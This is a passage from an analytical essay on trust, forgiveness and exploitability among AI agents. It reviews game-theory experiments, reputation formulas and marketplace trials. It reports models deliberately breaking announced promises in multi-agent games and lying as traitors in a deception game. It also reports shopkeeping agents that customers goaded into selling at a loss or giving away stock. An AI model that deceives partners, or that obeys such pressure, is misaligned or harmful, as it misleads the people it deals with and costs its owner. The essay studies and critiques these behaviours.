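Flash's checks explain only part of its poor result. With a reliable D, the checks cost each agent about 1.9 of its four coins, so agents that always escaped would have kept about 2.1. Flash scored 0.86 because its agents often died. In the conditions where D sometimes failed, only 44 percent of its agents survived, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1, and 99 percent of the deaths happened because nobody had volunteered.

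Chen concludes that constant checking is not a safe policy when delay is harmful. That is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that distrust caused the delay. Flash may have been worse at deciding when it knew enough, regardless of how much it trusted its teammates. The rules also penalise waiting severely, and a game in which a wrong password killed everyone would favour more cautious models. The best amount of checking depends on the penalties for delay and for mistakes.

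The middle of the ranking changed with D's behaviour. Gemini Pro scored higher than Sonnet when D was reliable (3.8 against 3.1) but lower after two early failures (1.9 against 2.7). A company that tested the two models only with reliable partners would have chosen Gemini Pro.

Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and the reliable condition only five times. The fall in checking among the first four models and the concentration on D by GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro are still large enough to be convincing, but differences between schedules are less certain. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, so a check settled whether an answer was right. Checking a translation or a legal opinion usually leaves some doubt, so a failed check is weaker evidence against the partner.

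### Forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma

Chen's D gains nothing by being wrong, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, profits by defecting against a cooperative partner. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

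Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play ten rounds against a script that defected in the first round and cooperated after that. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It did the same in most versions of the prompt, including ones with different cover stories.

GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it was also profitable because the scripted partner never retaliated. GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with 74 if it had resumed cooperating in the third round. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. It seems to have understood that the partner would cooperate and taken advantage of that. Defection in this game can therefore come from distrust, revenge or greed, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

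Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, changed the result, and GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round. People also forgive more readily when they know that partners can make mistakes. Another early study, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), likewise found that GPT-4 seldom returned to cooperation after both players had defected, even when instructed to care about fairness.

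#### Tournaments between models

Later experiments found large differences between companies' models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments in which language models played against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Matches ended at random, so no player knew which round would be last.

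The final tournament included three small models, a statistical algorithm and a player that chose at random. After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again in the next round 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 percent. Successful players gained copies as the tournament went on. Claude, the most forgiving of the three models, still went from four copies to five, while Gemini rose to six and GPT-4o mini fell to three.

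These percentages vary between tournaments. In an earlier tournament with the same chance of ending after each round, but mostly against classic strategies, GPT-4o mini forgave only 16 percent of the time and Gemini only 3 percent. Part of the difference may come from the partners, since a single defection by a cooperative partner is easier to forgive than the fifth by a hostile one. Both models also forgave more when the researchers kept a random player in the population. Each tournament ran only once.

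Affonso reports much lower cooperation rates for newer models. In the round after a partner defected, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3 percent. Affonso calls the Claude model a strict reciprocator and the Gemini models grudge-holders.

The figures do not support that distinction very well. A player using tit for tat never cooperates immediately after a defection, and neither does a player that never forgives, so both have a rate of zero. But the tit for tat player forgives completely once its partner cooperates again. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at how they act after the partner returns to cooperating, as Akata and colleagues did with their script. Affonso also tested the largest models only once against each opponent in each game, so a gap of four percentage points between them means little.

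#### Apologies and amends

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) provides more direct evidence about newer models. The researchers told two copies of the same model how their last round had ended, let each apologise, and then asked both for their next move. The table covers cases in which one copy had defected against a cooperative partner and then apologised.

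| Model | Wronged copy cooperated next | Apologising copy cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 48% |

Most of these models forgave far more often than GPT-4 had in 2023, although the prompt only described the betrayal. Gemini's apologies were almost perfectly reliable, but the betrayed copies of Gemini accepted fewer than half of them. These copies may have doubted the apologies, or they may have expected the other copy to cooperate and defected to exploit it.

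When Claude did not apologise, its wronged copy cooperated only 46 percent of the time. The apology may not have caused the difference, because the models chose when to apologise and may have done so in situations that already favoured cooperation. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini apologised and offered to take over part of the partner's penalty, both copies went on to cooperate, but the same offer from Claude or Mistral did not have this result.

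Actions can repair trust too. In a single demonstration in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and both earned more if both kept their quantities low. When the researchers raised one agent's quantity to 5.6, the other retaliated by choosing 5. After the first agent dropped to 2.5, the other went back to 3.75, which earns the pair the most if both choose it.

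#### Split or steal

Smaller models can behave very differently from one another in the same conversation-based game. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma where players chose to split or steal. The models played as 20 Portuguese characters, some trusting and some vengeful, and chatted with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini before each choice.

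Both players split in about 74 percent of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games, while Google's two Gemma models often played what the researchers classified as tit for tat or permanent retaliation. Talk of vengeance increased after a character was exploited, but talk of forgiveness barely changed.

The label "permanent retaliation" can overstate how unforgiving an agent is. Leon and colleagues' published rule applies it to any agent that splits in the first round and, after some theft by its partner, steals in every later round. If the partner steals in the final round, there are no later rounds to check, so an agent that had stolen even once would get the label despite forgiving every earlier theft. The partner also had no fixed strategy, so a model that always split may have been forgiving or may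 have faced few thefts. The study is stronger evidence that small models often cooperate than that they retaliate permanently.

### Losing trust faster than regaining it

Chen compares the models' slow recovery with psychological findings that bad impressions of people outweigh good ones. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also cites experiments in which both people and language models struggled to restore trust after a betrayal. This similarity does not show that models share a human bias.

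Even with the simple evidence counter, trust falls faster than it recovers. After three correct answers, the estimated chance of failure is 20 percent (1/5). One failure raises it to 33 percent (2/6), and it takes four more correct answers to bring it back to 20 percent (2/10). When a partner has a good record, a failure carries more information than another success because it is less expected.

To show that a model overreacts, a study would have to find that its trust recovers more slowly than the evidence justifies. Sonnet may overreact to two early failures, but it seems too trusting after two separate failures. Chen did not have people play the escape game, so nobody knows whether people would recover trust more slowly than the models or be equally affected by the timing of failures.

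### Mistakes and betrayals

Agent D's wrong answers in the escape game are mistakes that it does not profit from, and the other agents have no sign that it meant harm. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a partner that has become unreliable, which is useful for an agent that depends on other agents' software. It doesn't test whether a model would react more strongly to a partner that failed on purpose, so it provides no direct evidence of betrayal aversion.

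The prisoner's dilemma comes closer to betrayal, because the partner gains from defecting. But a partner that defects is also likely to defect again, so even an agent with no feelings about betrayal would have reason to protect itself. Telling GPT-4 that partners could make mistakes comes closest in these studies to separating error from intent. However, this also changes what GPT-4 should expect, since a partner that defected by accident is more likely to cooperate in the next round.

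Models can regain some trust in partners that deliberately misled them. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 agents in groups of five announced what they would contribute to a shared pool, and almost all of them broke their word in the first round. As broken promises fell to 8 percent over ten rounds, the agents' average trust in one another rose from 1.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. These ratings are self-reported and don't measure whether the agents chose to rely on a partner.

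Chen's game could test betrayal aversion better if it were run in two versions. In one, D would give wrong answers because of a calculation error. In the other, D would give the same wrong answers in the same games because it earned coins when a teammate died. Both prompts would give the same chance of a wrong answer in the next game, and the agents would confirm in a separate conversation that they believed it. Any extra checks in the second version would then be a response to betrayal itself.

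Without that control, extra checks of a treacherous partner could be sensible, because a dishonest translator can deliver good work until the checks stop, whereas a faulty translation program makes errors whether or not anyone checks.

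## How to measure what a hostile partner can take

A hostile partner can wait to cheat until the agent has committed the most money. Testing an agent with partners that merely make mistakes therefore gives little idea of how much it could lose to a hostile one.

### Rising stakes

To put a number on exploitability, an experimenter takes what the agent could have secured by refusing to deal and subtracts what it gets from the partner best suited to exploit it:

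exploitability = payoff from refusing − lowest average payoff with any partner

Suppose an agent plays five rounds of the trust game with $10 to spend in each. If it never sends anything, it finishes with $50. Instead, it starts small and raises its stake as long as the partner returns at least half of the tripled money. In the first four rounds, it sends $2, $4, $6 and $8 and gets back $3, $6, $9 and $12, for a gain of $10. In the fifth, it sends $10 and the partner keeps all $30. The agent finishes with $50, the same as if it had sent nothing, while the partner has made $60.

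The agent breaks even only because its last stake is fairly small. If it has $20 in the last round and sends all of it, it gains $10 and then loses $20, so it ends up $10 worse off than if it had refused.

A partner that returns half of the tripled money gives the agent a profit of 50 cents on each dollar sent. The agent therefore loses money overall if the partner keeps a stake that is more than half the total of the earlier stakes. This is always true of an agent that doubles its stake every time. Sending $1, $2, $4 and $8 earns it $7.50, and then it loses its next stake of $16.

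The partner can keep everything in a round before the last one. The table shows what happens if it does and the agent then stops sending.

| Partner keeps everything in | Agent's result compared with refusing | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −$2 | $6 |
| Round 2 | −$3 | $15 |
| Round 3 | −$3 | $27 |
| Round 4 | −$2 | $42 |
| Round 5, stake of $10 | $0 | $60 |
| Round 5, stake of $20 | −$10 | $90 |
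| No round, last stake of $10 | +$15 | $45 |

If the last stake is $10, a partner that only wants money should wait until round 5. A partner that wants the agent to lose should cheat in round 2 or 3, so the agent's exploitability is $3. If the last stake is $20, both partners should wait until round 5, and exploitability is $10.

Small changes to the agent's rule can matter as much as the size of the last stake. Suppose the agent raises its stake whenever it gets its own money back. The partner can then return exactly $2, $4, $6 and $8, so that the agent breaks even, and keep everything in the last round. Exploitability rises to $10 with the smaller last stake and $20 with the larger one.

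### Why average results hide it

Suppose the agent with the $20 last stake plays 100 partners. Ninety-five return half every time, and the agent gains $20 from each. The other five cheat in the last round, and it loses $10 to each. Its average result is:

(95 × 20 − 5 × 10) / 100 = $18.50

This average could falsely reassure an owner, because it depends on how many of the partners are hostile, and that share can change once people learn how the agent behaves. A cheat who makes $90 from one game has good reason to open another account and play again.

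This agent would make money on average until two-thirds of its partners were hostile, so positive exploitability alone is not a reason to stop trading. Low exploitability is not enough to make an agent good either. When told to maximise profit, o1-mini never sends anything, so it has an exploitability of zero but gains nothing from good partners. A test should report both what an agent earns from good partners and what it can lose to the worst one.

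#### Searching for the worst partner

No experimenter can try every partner, so any measured exploitability is a lower bound. A reasonable search would start with scripted partners: one that keeps everything from the first round, one that returns half until a chosen round and then keeps everything, and one that returns just enough to keep the agent sending. The experimenter could then have another language model play the partner and reward it for how much it takes from the agent, because it may find a weakness that the scripts miss.

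Picking the worst result from many scripts exaggerates the loss. If 20 scripts are equally harmful and each script's measured average loss is uncertain by about $1, the worst of the 20 will look almost $1.90 more harmful than it is. The experimenter should therefore use one set of games to find the worst script and a new set to measure how much the agent loses to it.

### Broken promises

If agents can talk before they act, a hostile partner can also make promises, which cost nothing. *When Agents Lie* tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick use them. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each, and every round had three stages:

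1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents take turns announcing an action, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its real action.

An agent breaks a promise if its action differs from its announcement. The researchers counted a broken promise as planned if the announcement also differed from the agent's private plan. They counted it as impulsive if the agent planned to cooperate, announced that it would, and then did not.

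The table covers groups in which all five agents were the same model. Each cell shows how often the agents broke a promise, followed by the share of those broken promises that they had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (splitting a bill) | 97%, 100% planned | 27%, 98% planned | 98%, 100% planned |
| El Farol (going to a bar that may be full) | 49%, 32% planned | 37%, 74% planned | 99%, 100% planned |
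| Tragedy of the commons (fishing in a shared lake) | 74%, 54% planned | 54%, 89% planned | 10%, 28% planned |
| Volunteer's dilemma (somebody must bear a cost) | 29%, 4% planned | 62%, 44% planned | 66%, 87% planned |
| Public goods (paying into a shared pool) | 26%, 92% planned | 20%, 92% planned | 88%, 95% planned |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15%, 76% planned | 0% | 25%, 75% planned |

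Across all the games, the agents had planned about four in five of their broken promises. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept its word in every round of the weakest link game but broke it most of the time in the volunteer's dilemma.

The prompt may have raised these rates. It told the agents to maximise their own outcome, and it asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which hints that the answers could differ. Like any written reasoning, the private plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

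### Who lost, and how much

Some broken promises don't hurt anybody. In the diner's dilemma, groups of five Llamas usually said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, and each agent earned $2.99 a round on average. Groups of five GPT-5.2 agents broke their word just as often, but they did so by ordering the expensive dish, and each earned $2.00.

The rules of this game let us work out what an agent could have secured. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but pays only a fifth of the increase, or $1.20. The switch therefore leaves the diner $3.80 better off and costs each of the other four $1.20.

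Each diner earns $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who orders the cheap dish while the others order the expensive one loses $1.80. Always ordering the expensive dish guarantees at least $2, so $2 replaces the payoff from refusing to deal.

| Group | Each Llama earned | Each other agent earned | Llama's loss against the safe $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
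| One Llama announcing first, four GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 | $1.18 |
| One Llama announcing last, four GPT-5.2 | $0.23 | $2.68 | $1.77 |
| One Llama announcing first, four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 | $1.98 |
| One Llama announcing last, four Claude | −$0.10 | $2.67 | $2.10 |
| Four Llamas, one Claude announcing first | $1.95 | $5.99 | $0.05 |
| Two Llamas, three GPT-5.2 | $4.38 | $1.53 | none |

A lone Llama lost money in all four cases, and the gap lasted all ten rounds even though the agents saw everyone's orders after each round. When the Llama announced first, the payoffs are consistent with the others always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama ordering the cheap one in 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude.

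The researchers measure exploitation by the gap between what the two kinds of agent earned, which can overstate what the lower earners lost. One Claude among four Llamas earned about $4 a round more than they did, the largest gap in the table. But the Llamas earned only five cents less than the safe payoff they could have secured, because they benefited from one another's cheap orders. In the El Farol game, one Claude announcing last earned $8.55 a round, while the four Llamas earned $0.04 each. Staying at home always pays nothing in that game, so the Llamas did no worse than they could have guaranteed.

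Losses in the public goods game were also small. An agent that keeps all its tokens is guaranteed a payoff of at least 5, and a lone Llama that announced first averaged 4.87 among GPT-5.2 agents and 4.85 among Claude agents. Splitting a bill is unusually dangerous because each cooperating agent directly subsidises the others.

#### Whether Llama trusted the announcements

The researchers suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. It also lost more when it announced last, after hearing the other four, as it would if it relied on their announcements.

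Other results fit this explanation less well. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish and then almost all ordered the cheap one, so they hardly believed one another's announcements. Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish. And when two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the GPT-5.2 agents were the ones that fell below the safe $2. Repeating the games without announcements would be a useful check, because a lone Llama's loss would disappear if it came from believing the others and stay the same if it came from playing badly.

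When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, neither model exploited the other. All five agents ordered the expensive dish every time and earned $2. In the first round, about 90 percent falsely announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although their earnings had not changed. An agent can therefore rate a partner as highly trustworthy because it is open about acting selfishly.

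### Telling lies and spotting them

How much a liar can take depends on how well it lies and how well its partner spots lies. Curvo (2025) tried to measure both abilities with a game called *The Traitors*. In each game, three agents were traitors who knew one another and secretly worked against the other seven. These seven faithful players knew only how many traitors there were. Each night the traitors removed a faithful player, and each day the survivors talked and then voted to remove a suspect. The traitors won if the number of faithful players fell to the number of traitors, and the faithful won if they removed every traitor.

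Curvo ran ten games with each of three models.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

GPT-4o's faithful players did much worse than they would have by guessing at random. At the first vote, each of them chooses from eight other players, three of whom are traitors, so a random vote names a traitor 37.5 percent of the time. After a second night, this rises to 50 percent if no traitor has been eliminated. The conversation seems to have led GPT-4o's players away from the right answer, and they would have lost less by ignoring it. A lone Llama in the diner's dilemma would also have done better to ignore what the others announced.

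Curvo suggests that models may be getting better at deceiving faster than at detecting deception, but these games can't establish that because the same model played every role in each game. GPT-4o's traitors may have survived because they lied well or because GPT-4o's faithful players were easy to fool. Putting GPT-4o traitors among DeepSeek-V3 players, and the reverse, would separate the two abilities. Curvo's software allows mixed groups, but the published games did not use them. The sample is also small, at ten games per model, and all three models date from 2024.

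### Weak bargaining and misplaced trust

In a market, an agent can also do badly without anybody lying to it. Suppose again that the translation is worth $600 to the shop. If the purchasing agent pays $350 to a translator who would have accepted $200, it has bargained badly, but the shop still gains $250. If it pays only $200 but the translation is worthless, the shop loses the full $200. Weak bargaining usually reduces the owner's gain, while misplaced trust can leave the owner worse off than if the agent had refused the deal.

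#### Better and worse hagglers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a clear example of weak bargaining. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then haggled for them without further human input. In the version of the market where employees exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

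People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. An owner is unlikely to notice that a better agent would have saved $2.45.

Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard. This made no significant difference to whether their items sold, or to the sale price once Anthropic had adjusted for their higher asking prices. These employees didn't pay less as buyers either.

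A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), found the same pattern in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did.

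This seems to conflict with the trust game, where new instructions moved o3-mini from sending nothing to sending everything. But Li and colleagues changed what the model was trying to achieve, whereas the employees in *Project Deal* mostly changed how their agents bargained. Telling an agent to seek risk can change whom it relies on, but telling it to haggle harder doesn't make it more skilled. An owner may therefore be able to correct misplaced trust through instructions but need a better model to correct weak bargaining.

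*Project Swap* also found that agents can make poor deals with any partner because they know too little about their owners. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared the ranking with one that the agent made from the chat. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that this lack of information was the main reason the market fell short. A test of bargaining or trust should therefore tell the agent exactly what each outcome is worth to its owner.

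#### What a winning score leaves out

The result of a negotiation does not show how the winning agent won. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents achieved better outcomes against other AI agents in an international competition run by MIT. Warmth may have helped both sides reach agreements they would otherwise have missed, which would not be exploitation. It could also have made the other agents less careful. Buyl and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt the second explanation, since small talk did little to raise how much models invested, though it did make them easier to persuade.

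Yale researchers have a much larger set of results, from 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale promised some of the clearest answers yet about which system wins and why, but Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes that the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner. The most useful detail for measuring trust would be how often the winner's claims were true.

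#### Sellers that gave away their stock

An agent can bargain so badly that its owner would have been better off had it refused to deal. In an earlier project, Anthropic had a modified version of Claude run a shop for its employees, who goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

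Both shops would have done better to refuse, so these losses count towards exploitability whatever caused them. The cause still matters to the owner because the remedy depends on it. If an agent gives in to pressure, a minimum price that it cannot change would prevent the loss. If it believes a false story, such as that its owner has approved a giveaway, it needs a way to check the story. The shops' customers were looking for weaknesses, which ordinary customers mostly don't do, so the losses are a better guide to the worst case than to normal trading.

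#### Measuring the two losses separately

An experimenter can separate what a buyer loses through weak bargaining from what it loses through misplaced trust by running the same negotiations twice. In one version, an intermediary holds the payment and releases it only if the seller delivers what it promised. The seller then gains nothing by lying, so any difference between two buying agents' results comes from how well they bargain. In the other version, the seller gets the money immediately and is free to break its promise.

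In an invented example with the intermediary, the shop's agent gains an average of $300 per translation and the best agent tested gains $360, so weak bargaining costs the shop $60 a job. Without the intermediary, and with some hostile sellers in the market, the shop's agent gains $180, which is $120 less.

Poor judgement accounts for only part of that $120, because even a careful buyer will sometimes meet a cheat it could not have spotted. If the best agent's average falls by $50, from $360 to $310, then about $70 of the shop's $120 comes from trusting the wrong sellers or turning down good ones. The experimenter could examine the deals each agent refused to see how much of the $70 comes from each mistake. To find the agent's exploitability, the experimenter would replace the mixture of sellers with the single seller that takes the most from the agent.

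## How to work out the right amount of trust

The best agent in a test may still trust its partners too much or too little, so comparing agents does not show how much trust would have been right. The agent's owner can work that out from the partner's record, the amounts at stake and the price of checking on the partner. The calculation is short if the partner's reliability never changes, but the owner needs extra protection if the partner may be behaving well only until there is more to steal.

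Suppose the shop's purchasing agent usually pays $105 for a batch of packaging. A new supplier offers the same batch for $100, payable in advance. If the supplier delivers, the shop gains $5. If it keeps the money and sends nothing, the shop loses $100. The supplier has filled all eight of its orders so far.

### From a record to a probability

A perfect record over eight orders is weaker evidence than it looks, because a supplier that delivers only 80 percent of the time would fill eight in a row about one time in six. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, allow for this by using a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible level of reliability is, given the record. The curve starts flat, so every level from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. Each success then shifts it towards high reliability and each failure shifts it back. After r successes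 and s failures, the average of the curve is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A stranger therefore gets an estimate of 1/2. Eight successes raise it to 9/10, or 0.90, and one failure after that lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82. (The evidence counter that served as a yardstick for the models in Chen's escape game is the same rule, applied to failures.)

A supplier with 89 successes and 9 failures also has an estimate of 0.90, so for a single order it is as good a choice as the supplier with eight successes. But one more failure would lower its estimate only to 0.89, so the agent has much less left to learn about it.

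Partners can change, for example when a translation agent switches to a cheaper model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply all earlier counts by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 whenever a new result comes in. With a factor of 0.9, a result from 20 orders ago counts for about an eighth as much as a new one. After 100 successes, a failure lowers the ordinary estimate only from 0.990 to 0.981, but it lowers the discounted estimate from 0.917 to 0.833. However, discounting also limits the agent to about ten orders' worth of evidence, so no partner's estimate can rise above 0.917.

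The agent also has to decide which results count as evidence. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes a task in which a partner does two kinds of job, and its ability at one is unrelated to its ability at the other. A success at the second kind should not change the agent's estimate of the partner's ability at the first. Chu and Huang also point out that success with help is limited evidence that a partner can work alone.

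A flat starting curve is convenient but often wrong. If 90 percent of orders in a marketplace go well, the agent could treat a newcomer as if it already had nine successes and one failure. But with such a generous start, a supplier whose estimate has fallen below a newcomer's can gain by opening a new account. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a system called Sporas that gives newcomers the lowest possible reputation, so that users never gain by changing identity. This rule puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

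A language model can leave all of this arithmetic to an ordinary program. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the transcript of a negotiation and counts the good and bad signs for each partner, and the program turns the counts into an estimate.

### What the stakes require

Let p be the chance that the partner delivers, g the gain if it does and l the loss if it doesn't. If refusing is worth nothing, relying on the partner pays on average when:

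p × g > (1 − p) × l

p > l / (l + g)

For the packaging, the threshold is 100/105, or 0.952. The estimate of 0.90 for the supplier is too low, and relying on it would lose an average of $5.50 per order. Starting from the flat curve, the supplier would need 20 successes in a row to pass. If the agent discounts old results by a factor of 0.9, the supplier can never pass, however well it behaves. The factor would have to be about 0.95 or higher.

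On the translation, the shop stands to gain $400 or lose $200, so the threshold is only one-third, and even a stranger with an estimate of 0.50 is a good bet. (In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the same formula gives 2/7.) The right amount of trust can therefore differ greatly between two deals with the same partner. An agent told to "only deal with partners that are at least 90 percent reliable" would lose money on packaging and miss most of the profitable translations.

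The gain and loss should include everything that matters to the owner. If a late batch of packaging would stop the shop from sending out its own orders, that harm belongs in l. The extra harm of a loss that the shop can't easily absorb belongs there too.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose that, before the agent pays, a courier will check for $1 whether the right goods are packed and ready to leave. The courier is never wrong. The agent can rely on the supplier without checking, check first and pay only if the goods are there, or refuse the deal.

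| Chance of delivery | Rely | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −$89.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| 0.90 | −$5.50 | $3.50 | $0 |
| 0.97 | $1.85 | $3.85 | $0 |
| 0.995 | $4.48 | $3.98 | $0 |

If the check costs c, checking beats relying when (1 − p) × l, the average loss the check prevents, is greater than c. Here, that is any p below 0.99. Checking beats refusing when p × g is greater than c, which here is any p above 0.20. The agent should therefore refuse when p is below 0.20, check when p is between 0.20 and 0.99, and rely on the supplier without checking when p is above 0.99.

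The cheap check lets the agent deal with many suppliers that it would otherwise have to refuse. But it also raises how reliable a supplier must be before the agent relies on it without checking, from 95.2 to 99 percent. If the agent starts with a flat prior, a supplier would need 99 successes in a row to meet that standard. When a failure costs a hundred times as much as a check, an agent that often checks a good partner isn't being too distrustful.

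Most real checks miss some problems. Suppose the courier never rejects good orders but catches only half of the bad ones, and the supplier's estimate is 0.90. If the order passes, the chance that it is good rises to 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, still below the threshold of 0.952. The agent should refuse whether the order passes or fails, so the check is worth nothing. The courier has to catch more than 55 percent of bad orders before a pass can change the decision, and more than 65 percent before the check is worth $1.

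A test of a partner is worth nothing if the result cannot change the decision, however much it reveals about the partner. This is easy to overlook because learning more about a partner feels useful. Chu and Huang gave models 74 tasks in which they could test a partner before deciding whether to replace it. In 17 of the tasks, no available test could reduce later costs. In another task, a test could change the decision, but it cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by only 0.046 on average.

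#### Learning from the work itself

An agent can also learn about a partner by relying on it, as long as the result shows who was responsible. In one of Chu and Huang's tasks, an agent can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. If it follows a single adviser, it learns whether that adviser was right, which helps with the next two decisions. Over all three decisions, the average cost is 8.681 for following one adviser and 9.282 for starting with both.

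Chu and Huang find the best action in such cases by working backwards from the last decision. For every record the agent might have by then, they find the action with the smallest average loss. For each earlier decision, they add each action's immediate loss to the average loss from continuing as well as possible. An action with a larger immediate loss can therefore be the best choice because of what it reveals. Refusing to deal usually reveals nothing, which is another reason to try small orders with a new partner.

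### Partners that wait for a bigger prize

All these calculations treat the partner like a biased coin, but a strategic partner can choose when to fail. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

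A hundred honest sales of $10 are weak evidence of what a seller will do with $135,805. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that trivial sales can't dominate a rating. This makes a false record more expensive to build, but a large enough theft can still pay for it. The forgetting factor can also help a cheat, because an old betrayal counts for less as new successes come in. A partner can betray, behave well for a while and then betray again, which researchers call strategic oscillation.

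Even a small chance of such a plan can matter more than the whole record. Suppose the packaging supplier's record suggests it would deliver 99 percent of the time if honest, but the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the supplier built the record to steal this payment. The chance of delivery is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the agent shouldn't pay without checking. More good orders barely help, because a supplier with such a plan would have filled them too. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a general way to plan against a mixture of predicted and worst-case behaviour, including in games where both sides can gain.

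#### Why a known last round matters

If the partner only wants money, the agent can estimate when cheating would pay. Suppose the supplier makes $15 on each honest order, could steal $100, and knows that the shop will drop it if it cheats. With ten orders left, honesty would earn the supplier $150, so it does better by staying honest. With six left, honesty would earn only $90, so cheating pays. The supplier gains the most from cheating on the last order, when honesty would earn only $15.

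If the agent refuses the last order, the supplier has the same reason to cheat on the one before it, as in the repeated trust game. An uncertain ending can solve this problem. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another order, the supplier can expect an average of ten orders, counting the current one, so honesty is always worth $150 to it. The agent should therefore avoid announcing when it plans to stop buying. If both sides know the date, the agent should pay less in advance, or pay on delivery, as the date approaches.

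A partner that can return under a new name, or that wants to harm the shop no matter what it loses by doing so, will not respond to these incentives. The agent needs a limit on how much it can lose to such a partner.

### Risking only what has been won

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out such a limit for zero-sum games like two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A poker player can use an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a certain average result against any opponent but often fails to take advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes. A player who departs from it to win more can be exploited in turn, possibly by an opponent who was only pretending to be weak.

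Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the player may risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how it works:

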